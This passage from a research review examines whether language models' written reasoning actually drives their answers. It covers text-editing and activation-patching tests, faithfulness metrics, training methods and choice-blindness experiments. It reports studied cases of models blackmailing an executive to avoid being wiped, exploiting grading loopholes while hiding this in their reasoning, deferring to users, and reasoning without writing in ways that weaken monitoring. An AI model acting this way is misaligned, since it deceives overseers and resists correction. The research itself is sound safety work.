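The researchers changed one written number, such as the second 511 to 611, and checked what the model wrote next. If it wrote 641 after "611 + 30 =", the result depended on the written number. If it wrote 541, the result came from somewhere else. Across five steps and 256 sums, the model wrote the result that matched the changed number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it just had to copy the total after "So the sum is", it copied an altered total only about half the time.

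In a second experiment, the model carried on writing after the edit. Two people sorted 60 of these continuations into four kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted all 3,072:

| What the model did | Example | People's count | Claude's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: it pointed out the error and fixed it | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: it carried the error into its final answer | For 252 + 175, it went on from "352 + 70 = 822" to 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
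| Recovery: it added an unnecessary step that cancelled the error | 252 + 175 became 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: it worked out a wrong total, then stated the right one | For 148 + 753, the working reached 601 and the model wrote 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues regard corrections and follow-throughs as signs of reasoning, and recoveries and overrides as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. But the model could have made the recovery in the table without already knowing that the total was 427, because it could have calculated 325 from the question as 500 − 175. The override is a clearer sign of justification, because the working led to one number and the model stated another.

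The researchers acknowledge that corrections are ambiguous. The model may have checked 112 + 100, or it may have detected that 812 wouldn't lead to an answer it already had. The people's percentages are also rough, because their 60 continuations came from only five sums, with 12 edits to each. Still, in about two-thirds of all cases, the model openly responded to an error that was there only because of the edit.

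### How an edit changes what the model uses

A network processes each token in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention controls how much information the current position takes from each earlier token. Kang and colleagues suspected that the model takes less from an altered number than it would have taken from the original. They recorded attention patterns on 20 other sums without edits, then forced the model to use those patterns on sums with an edit. These are the results for the step 511 + 30:

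| Attention | How often the model wrote the altered result |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust to the edit | 21.1% |
| Frozen, with patterns from unedited sums | 73.3% |
| Frozen, with patterns from other edited sums | 14.7% |

(The match with the 73.3% of corrections is a coincidence.) The third row is a control. If freezing had raised the rate only by disturbing the model, patterns from edited sums should have raised it too. An ordinary editing test would therefore suggest that the model rarely uses the written number at this step, although it would use the number most of the time with its usual attention.

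This is good evidence that the edit changed the process it was supposed to measure, but the results at the other steps were less consistent. Patterns from unedited sums generally raised the rate. However, the model often wrote random-looking numbers at the first addition, and both kinds of freezing lowered the rate where it had to copy the total. The researchers had also put all 256 chains of thought into one standard format, so even the unedited chains were not exactly the model's own.

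Before the attention test, they had used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. They replaced the activations at the number 511 with those from a run containing the altered number, one layer at a time. The model mostly wrote the altered result when they did this in layers 5 to 19, and the original result when they did it in earlier or later layers. They infer that the early layers check the text for errors, so a change made after that check goes undetected. By the last layers, the model has already taken the information it uses from the number.

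They also subtracted what they call a "doubt" direction, which other researchers had linked to backtracking. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%. But the average difference between edited and unedited activations was barely aligned with that direction, so it remains unclear how the network detects an edit.

### When two causes are each enough

A simpler reason why changing 511 might have no effect is that the number appears twice in the working. The model wrote the altered result 9.4% of the time when the researchers changed only the first copy, 21.1% when they changed only the second, and every time when they changed both.

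An outcome is overdetermined if it has several causes and each would be enough without the others. Imagine that the hospital's model recommends B if B leads A by at least 2 points, and otherwise recommends A. The written reasoning adds 3 points to B's lead, and a direct route from the résumés adds another 3:

| Written reasoning | Direct route | B's lead | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 6 | B |
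| Removed | Present | 3 | B |
| Present | Removed | 3 | B |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | A |

When either of two causes is enough to produce a decision, removing only one changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time would make both seem irrelevant. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such tests systematically miss redundant causes and that redundancy is very common in neural networks.

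It also describes preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another would produce it if the first failed. Suppose the direct route adds nothing while the reasoning is present, but adds 3 points once the reasoning is removed. B's normal lead is then 3 points, all from the reasoning. Yet the four recommendations are the same as before, and removing the reasoning still changes nothing. Networks do contain backup components that become active only when researchers disable the usual ones.

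Changing both copies of a number gets round the first problem. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern at the end of the working, where the total appears twice. Changing only the last total never changed the final answer, but changing both changed it 99.2% of the time. They suggest that when the two copies of 511 disagree, the model usually recalculates the number from the original sum, which they would count as justification. But the model used two wrong copies when they matched, so it can't simply have been producing an answer it had already computed.

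In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to score each reasoning step. They alter the numbers in a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Each time, they measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, and the score is the average size of the two changes. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.94 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 with them altered, the score is (0.01 + 0.50)/2, or about 0.26. The first measurement alone would have made the step look useless.

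Even by this fairer measure, about 35% of the steps that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a set of maths problems scored 0.005 or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60%. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. But both measurements leave the question intact, so they never test the last row of the hospital's table, and the score can still miss redundancy between the reasoning and a direct route.

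### Replacing activations instead of words

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used activation patching in a task where they could predict exactly what the answer should become. The model follows a chain of facts about invented names. For instance, the prompt might say that Dax's mentor is Grunkum, that Grunkum's neighbour is Plib and that Torvo's neighbour is Wesk, then ask for the neighbour of Dax's mentor. The test works like this:

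1. Run the model on this prompt. It writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and finally answers Plib.
2. Run it on a second prompt, in which Dax's mentor is Torvo. Save the activations at the point where it writes "Torvo".
3. Return to the first run and replace the activations at "Grunkum" with the saved ones, in a single layer.
4. Let the model continue, and count the step as load-bearing if the final answer is Wesk.

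Damage to the network could change the answer to almost anything, but it would rarely produce the predicted answer, Wesk. In Qwen3-4B, patching the right position produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a random position. When the researchers edited the written name instead, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched cases, editing the text produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its written steps.

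Kang and colleagues found the opposite error, since their text edits understated the model's normal reliance on a step. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Kang and colleagues | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Adding three-digit numbers | Following two to six invented facts |
| Main model | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
| When a step counts as used | The next number fits the edit | The final answer fits the edit |
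| Result of editing the text | 21.1% at the step 511 + 30 | 88.2% |
| Result of the internal intervention | 73.3%, with frozen attention | 76.9%, with patched activations |

The tasks probably explain most of the difference in the text-editing results. A model can detect that 111 + 400 isn't 611, and it has a second copy of the number to use instead. It can detect an altered name only by rechecking the relevant fact, and the prompt contains another fact that leads from that name to an answer. The different criteria don't explain the gap, since judging both experiments by final answers would widen it. Only 3.3% to 11.7% of the arithmetic continuations carried the error through to the final answer.

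It is harder to say why patching had less effect than editing the name. Patching may be an incomplete edit. If researchers replace the activations in layer 8, the earlier layers still contain the original name, and later tokens can take information from them. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also patched the fact in the prompt from which the model takes the name, and even this produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Some of the 11.4-point gap may come from patches that didn't fully work, rather than from steps the model didn't use. The two researchers recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds, but the arithmetic results show that such scores can also be far too low.

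The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate fell from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six. The researchers think its written steps become mere narration as problems get harder. But its text-editing score fell too, and a longer chain gives a weak model more chances to make an unrelated mistake that would also keep it from reaching the predicted answer.

### Are the tests measuring consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make a more general objection. Most tests change the model's input and compare its outputs. In their view, this measures self-consistency, or whether the outputs are consistent with each other, and not the process that produced them. Suppose the hospital's model recommends B, citing ten years of experience, and switches to A when testers remove that line from the résumé. Its outputs are consistent,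 but one part of the network might have produced the recommendation and another the explanation, with both responding to the same line. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that an explanation must be self-consistent to be faithful, but that self-consistency is not enough.

They also ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. When LLaMA 2-7B had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, an early and much weaker model, never changed its answer when they paraphrased its reasoning, cut it, planted mistakes in it or replaced it with dots. An unchanged answer counts as a success in the paraphrase test and a failure in the other three, so GPT-2 scored 100% on the paraphrase test and zero on the others.

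The tests measure different things, so they can disagree and still be useful, but no single score should be called "faithfulness". The objection is stronger for after-the-fact explanations than for chain of thought. If editing a chain of thought reliably changes the answer, the chain of thought must have some causal influence on it.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. Suppose the order of the résumés contributes 0.8 to the recommendation and the qualifications contribute 0.2, but they contribute 0.1 and 0.9 to the explanation. The cosine similarity between the two pairs is 0.35, well below the maximum of 1, so the recommendation and the explanation depend largely on different parts of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a step towards measuring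 faithfulness, but still a measure of self-consistency.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of the objection. A test that records only a model's responses to interventions can't distinguish a process that uses the reasoning from one that doesn't, if both respond identically. This is close to true by definition, but it matters for the hospital's model. The overdetermined and preempted versions make the same four recommendations, and only examining the activations could show whether the direct route was contributing. *SIFT* also tested several programs that classify reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, and found that over 80% of the instability in their verdicts came from random variation between runs.

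### Testing the tests on known cases

Researchers could check a metric against reasoning they knew to be post-hoc. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* creates such reasoning by training versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the working days between two dates. In the post-hoc version, each of 5,000 training prompts includes the correct answer, and the model learns to write ordinary reasoning before repeating that answer.

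The main metric for detecting this is necessity. If the model gives its answer probability *p* with the reasoning and *q* without it, then

necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

A score near zero means the model didn't need the reasoning. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 gives 0.67, so the metric can make a trivial change look large.

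Necessity separated the post-hoc models from the original on all three puzzles, and the gap grew during training. The paper reports average differences between models, so it doesn't show how often the metric would be right about a single chain of thought. This was also an easy test for the metric, because the prompt still contained the answer after the researchers removed the reasoning, and the model could copy it. A model that came to favour B because of the order of the résumés would have no answer in its prompt to copy.

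A model's written reasoning may still affect its final answer when the prompt already gives the correct one. The reasoning also ends in the correct answer, so the model could copy it from there instead of from the prompt, which is another case of overdetermination.

Artificial examples may also differ from natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to start from an answer and write reasoning for it. Probes trained on these examples failed to identify the chains of thought that people had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on answers that had changed because of a hint the model didn't mention did better, but only for some models.

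Tests that delete steps can score faithful reasoning lower than unfaithful reasoning. The same researchers suggest this is because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. Among correct answers, deleting a step changed the probability of the answer by 0.230 on average when people had judged the reasoning faithful, and by 0.405 when they had judged it post-hoc.

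*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place, so labelling the reasoning requires neither human judgement nor special training. On 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models, most metrics did little better than guessing. The best metric could tell a faithful chain from an unfaithful one about 70% of the time when given one of each, and the best result for single steps was 59%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these labels depend on particular tasks, so a metric might do better or worse elsewhere. But anyone who relies on these metrics now needs a reason to think they work on the task at hand.

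### Letting the model write the replacement

A gentler intervention, called resampling, lets the model replace its own sentence. Researchers stop the reasoning just before a sentence and have the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will say something different at that point, and all of them are text the model could have produced anyway.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences inserted into a model's reasoning from outside with sentences the model wrote itself. In the test scenario, a company plans to wipe an AI email assistant. The assistant has discovered that the executive in charge is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. The researchers added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other chains of thought hardly changed the rate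 of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had written at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the new sentence. In blackmail cases, the model changed its plan there about equally often after handwritten sentences (64.7%) and resampled ones (67.4%), although handwritten sentences more often had no visible effect (24.5%, compared with 11.4%). This suggests that models often react to a handwritten sentence at first and then return to their original plan. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, which could explain part of their greater effect.

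Models often restate a deleted idea, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea no longer appears, and count the attempts. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing plans for carrying out the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers think the statements about survival were probably post-hoc rationalizations, but add that a motive could still exist inside the network without depending on those sentences.

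Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study hints. They took reasoning from a model that had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, and gave the opening sentences to the same model without the suggestion. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model reached the professor's answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hinted reasoning also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the model does reason, but the hint biases it at many small points. This fits their results better than the idea that the model picks its answer first and then argues for it. But they chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and one chain of thought for each, so they can't say how common this is.

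Resampling is also limited, because it can only test changes that the model might make. If GPT-OSS-20B never writes that 111 + 400 is 611, resampling can't show what the model would do if it did.

Macar and colleagues' last experiment is close to the hospital's case. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Resampling showed that calling the candidate overqualified made the model less likely to choose an interview. Sentences that affected the decision appeared at somewhat different rates for different names. In a separate statistical analysis of eight résumés, differences in what the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was significant for only five résumés. The name therefore seems to have affected the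 decision largely through the written reasons, which almost never mention gender or ethnicity. The researchers had picked this model because its decisions varied from run to run. If the hospital's model recommended B every time, resampling would give the hospital much less to compare.

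## Can training make written reasons govern the answer?

Suppose the hospital finds that its model favours whichever résumé comes first, although its written reasons never mention the order. The developer could train the model to decide by the qualifications it lists, or train it to write that it favoured B partly because B's résumé came first. Either kind of training would make the reasons match the recommendation, but after the second kind the model might still favour the first résumé.

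In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues call these self-alignment, which changes a model's behaviour to fit its descriptions, and self-description, which changes the descriptions to fit the behaviour. They propose training models on groups of related answers instead of one answer at a time. A consistency function scores each group, for instance 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. For the résumés, the rule would require the same recommendation in both orders. Training also needs another objective, such as accuracy, because a model that recommended anyone called B would satisfy this rule.

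Pres and colleagues conjecture that each kind of training will help the other, since consistent behaviour is easier to describe. But consistency alone doesn't make reasons faithful, as Parcalabescu and Frank argued.

### Rewarding reasons that predict another answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn simulatability from a test into a reward. The main version of their method uses hints, and each round has five steps:

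1. The researchers add a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion of the answer. The changed question is the same one without the hint.
2. The model reasons and answers both questions.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the hinted question with the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the model answered without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state that the hint influenced it. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
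5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

In the hospital example, the hint is that B's résumé comes first. A simulator would predict from the three qualifications that B still wins when A's résumé comes first. If the model instead switched to A, the rewritten reasoning would include the résumé order as a factor in the decision.

A model can't succeed by blaming every hint, because the simulator would then make mistakes whenever a hint had changed nothing. Hase and Potts therefore combine two rates into one score:

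score = √(share of influenced answers caught × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A simulator that correctly flags 81% of the influenced answers but wrongly flags 36% of the others scores √(0.81 × 0.64), or 72%.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by at least 31 points on each of four sets of questions, covering logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the share of hint-influenced answers caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The best prompt, which described the test to Qwen3-235B, also raised that model's score, but left it 25 points below what training achieved. The gain from prompting suggests that the model could already tell, to some extent, when a hint had decided its answer.

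The method did much worse on two other kinds of change. For hints against an option, such as a label calling it incorrect, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly. They also tried general changes to the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". Predictions improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets this was because the answers had become easier to predict. Training on hints didn't carry over to general changes, or vice versa.

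Larger models gained more from training, though their reasoning wasn't more informative to begin with. With hints that hadn't appeared in training, Qwen3-4B rose from 35% to 61% and Qwen3-235B from 35% to 70%. The middle-sized model, with 30 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest, so the benefit of size may level off.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion, called the act minor and agreed with her, without saying that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still agreed with her. Readers of the trained model's reasoning can tell what it would have answered if she hadn't given her opinion.

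The model still deferred to her. Hase and Potts intend this, because their method rewards an accurate account of what influenced the answer, whether or not the influence was good. The rewritten training examples are composed to fit answers the model has already given. But the trained model writes the admission before its answer, so the admission could help produce that answer. To test this, researchers could delete the sentence about adjusting the response and let the model continue. If it then said that eating the doughnut was wrong, the deleted sentence had helped produce the original answer.

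### Rewarding reasons that carry information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This is the amount that the reasoning adds to what one could predict about the output from the question alone. To estimate it, they have the model write 16 chains of thought for the same question. The score for one of them is

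log(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output after all 16)

Suppose there are four comparisons of the résumés instead of 16, and the model recommends B with probability 0.9 after two of them and 0.1 after the other two. The average is 0.5, so a recommendation of B after one of the first two scores log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after all four, the score would be zero. A model that always recommends B therefore scores zero, whether or not it relies on its comparison.

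The estimate is partly a causal test, since it puts different reasoning after the same question and measures how the output's probability changes. The model also wrote all the reasoning itself, which avoids the problems of handwritten edits. But a high score doesn't show which part of the text matters. The model could open its reasoning with "I'll recommend B" and then list three reasons that have no effect on the answer, because it only has to repeat its opening line. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a post-hoc explanation, or one that quotes the answer, can also score above zero.

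Researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on programming, maths and translating theorems into a formal language. Each task had a loophole. In the maths task, for example, the grading program accepted any negative number as correct. Another model read the reasoning and judged whether the answer exploited the loophole.

When training rewarded only the grade, this judge became much less accurate on maths and theorems. The models wrote genuine-looking reasoning with correct steps, then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for reasoning the judge approved of made the judge less accurate on all three tasks. When training also rewarded mutual information, the judge stayed accurate. The models stopped using the loophole in programming, never started using it in maths, and used it less often in theorems.

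GPT-5.4-mini also rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Training reward | Programming | Maths | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Grade and judge's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Grade, approval and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In the maths column, most of the rise in such ratings came from rewarding the judge's approval, which had made the reasoning more misleading. A higher rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean more honest reasoning. Ratings of how easy the reasoning was to follow were close to 4 throughout, so they couldn't distinguish honest from misleading reasoning either.

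A model might also raise its mutual information by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no sign of this in the main experiments, so they trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions and told it what the reward favoured. The share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter. They consider this difference too small to matter, because another model judged that only about 1% of the responses deliberately tried to exploit the reward. The result still shows that repeating the answer in the reasoning can account for part of a higher score.

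Their theory also covers only properties of the output, such as whether a program uses a loophole. The effect of the résumés' order on the model's recommendation is a property of the process that led to the output. The reasoning could predict the recommendation perfectly without mentioning the order.

### Closing the direct route

Other methods are designed to make the answer depend on the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports promising results from training that sends information through the chain of thought instead of around it. *CASE* (2026) trains models on examples with altered reasoning, misleading instructions or no instructions, to strengthen the link from reasoning to answer and weaken the shortcut from question to answer. A mask then stops the model from attending directly to the question while it writes its answer. Across three models and four benchmarks, faithfulness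 scores were on average 37% higher in relative terms than with the strongest competing methods, so a score of 40 would become about 55.

The mask blocks only the most direct route from the question to the answer. The model has access to the question while it writes its reasoning, so B's place at the top could still make the comparison lopsided. The activations at each word of the comparison also contain information from the résumés, and the answer can draw on that information even if the words leave it out, much as the small model in Pfau and colleagues' experiment used its dots.

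*CRoS* (2026) rewards a model when the order of its reasoning steps affects its answer. To measure this, it shuffles the steps without changing their content and compares the probability of the original answer before and after. This suits a calculation in which each line uses the one before, but it suits the hospital's list less well. B's three qualifications support the recommendation in any order, so a model could base its decision on all three and get no reward.

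### Which measurements could tell the effects apart?

After any of these methods, reasons may govern the answer more, carry more information about it, or describe the model's behaviour better. An improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others, so researchers would have to run several tests before and after training:

| Test | What an improvement would show | What it would leave open |
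|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning and keep the question | The answer depends more on the text | Whether the text mentions everything that shaped it |
| Predict the output with and without the reasoning | The text carries more information about the output | Whether the information is in the reasons or in an early statement of the answer |
| Predict answers to kinds of changed question that training didn't include | The model describes its behaviour better | Whether the description helps produce the answer |

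There is some evidence that training can make written reasons more informative without giving them more influence over the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reasoning sometimes becomes more informative early in such training, even though nothing rewards this, but the gains depend heavily on the training data. When the reasoning became more informative, the model often attended to it less while producing the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to causal influence, but one would expect it to increase if the reasons had become more informative by gaining influence over the answer.

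### When training makes the reasons less informative

Ordinary training can also weaken the connection. The safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which the model's reasoning could affect its reward. When the model exploited a flaw in its grading, its reasoning failed to mention this 11.2% of the time at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning couldn't affect the reward, the rate of mention stayed roughly constant, so rewarding the reasoning probably caused the change.

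Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader doesn't fully prevent training from making that reasoning less informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. A model that learns to produce acceptable-looking answers may start writing acceptable-looking reasoning too. Training also reinforces reasoning that makes a rewarded answer more likely, because the answer is conditioned on the reasoning. The paper introduces two remedies that made the reasoning more informative without lowering performance.

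In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought, following instructions about it between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI took this as good news for anyone relying on the text. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), a later OpenAI study, found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase this control. More control doesn't necessarily make the text misleading, but readers can be less sure that it reflects what the model needed to work out.

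### Models that need less written reasoning

OpenAI also found that models trained from better base models can do more without writing any reasoning. A base model is the network after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at answering without written reasoning.

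Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Unlike dots, looping lets a network take more steps in sequence, which is the main thing written reasoning provides in a network without loops.

Researchers measure how well a model reasons without writing by the time a person would need for the hardest problems it can solve that way. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and counted a problem length as solved if the model succeeded half the time. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although Astra solved so many of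 the problems that the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found a similar jump. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), without written working Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best among the models tested.

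These figures measure what a model can do without written reasoning, and it may still use the reasoning when it writes some. But they show how much it could decide without relying on that reasoning. Comparing two résumés takes a person a few minutes, so a model like Astra might well be able to choose between A and B before writing anything, if its ability extends to judgements of this kind. Making the decision depend on the written comparison might then reduce what the model can do. Training it to report that the order of the résumés had influenced its choice would not, but the hospital would still have a recommendation that depended on the order.

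## When asked why afterwards, does a model report its reasons or make them up?

Suppose the hospital's model recommends B without first writing a comparison, then lists the three qualifications when the hospital asks why. The list came too late to affect the recommendation, but it could still accurately describe what caused it. The activations from when the model made the recommendation are still available as it writes the explanation, so the explanation could draw on information about the real causes. The model could also write whatever reasons usually accompany such a recommendation.

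### People who explain choices they didn't make

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. They talked about differences between the stockings that didn't exist. Their explanations were confabulations, which are false accounts of one's own reasons given without intent to deceive.

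In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident justifications for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts both experiments and adapts the second to written text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, they were shown the rejected reply on the next page, told they had picked it, and asked why. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91%. One person picked a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

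But the 91% overstates how often people invented reasons. Language models sorted the justifications by content, and Wu checked the results:

| What the justification drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply the person had rejected | 21.0% |
| None, because the person objected to the swap | 9.0% |

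Only the 21% are clear confabulations. In over a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even with the wrong reply in front of them. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed at the time and said nothing.

### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu also gave 200 pairs of replies to 15 language models. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply, and asked what made that one stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

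In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose reply B and called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for going off on a tangent.

These rates can't be compared directly with the human ones. Wu's participants had to rely on memory because the page no longer showed both replies, whereas the models still had both replies, their choice and their reasons in the conversation. A model could object just by using that earlier text, so an objection isn't evidence that it remembers preferring a reply.

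To test this, Wu had the models give only the letter of the option they chose, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models accepted it significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six kept objecting almost every time. Wu concludes that some models only check the claim against their own earlier words, while others go back to the original replies.

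However, the letter was still in the conversation and was enough to expose the false claim, yet R1 often failed to use it. A paragraph arguing for B may make the contradiction easier to notice than a single letter does. R1 may also have been deferring to the user. In a separate test, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better, and 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

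If the hospital kept only the letter B in the conversation and asked for reasons, the model could reread the résumés and write a new argument for B. The new reasons might match the old ones because the same model read the same résumés twice, even if neither list described what produced the recommendation.

### The secret number

Sometimes a model has no earlier choice to remember. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options. The prompt told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later questions asked which option it had chosen, and the models named one. The argument that they hadn't chosen it earlier has three steps:

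1. A model's internal state depends only on its parameters, which are fixed, and the text so far.
2. Every run of the game has the same text up to the final question, including the word "DONE". Every run is therefore in the same state.
3. When asked, the model might name option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Identical states can't account for the difference, so it must have arisen when the system picked a token at random from the model's probabilities.

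So no run contained a choice of 3 or 7 before the question. The shared state may favour some options, just as a model can favour an answer before it reasons, but it does so to the same degree in every run. Suppose it gives option 7 a probability of 0.3 and option 3 a probability of 0.2. If the model names 7, it could accurately report that it tends to favour 7, but nothing about its state in this run explains why it named 7 instead of 3.

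The models could stick to a secret choice when they had one. If the prompt stated that it was option 8, they later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Once a randomly picked option had become part of the conversation, they stuck to it about 99% of the time, and their explanations supported it.

In another control, the prompt told each model that it had chosen option 8 because 8 is an even-numbered option. When asked why, the models gave that reason. They can therefore report a reason that is already in the text, so a lack of this ability doesn't explain why they make up reasons elsewhere. But this is weak evidence that they know their own reasons, because the reason they repeated from the prompt was false. Shkolnikov had set the option in advance, and no model had chosen it for being even.

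The argument doesn't apply to a model that first writes hidden reasoning, because that reasoning would differ between runs and could contain a number. It also doesn't mean that a recommendation has no causes. If the hospital's model recommends B every time, its state after reading the résumés already determines the recommendation. But if it answers without reasoning and picks B in six runs out of ten, it may have good reasons for favouring B, but picking B this time was partly chance, so an explanation that makes B the only possible choice would be wrong.

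### Explaining a method the model didn't use

A model's explanation of its answer may differ from what actually caused the answer inside its network. When Claude added 36 and 59, its explanation described carrying the 1, but its network had used two parallel pathways.

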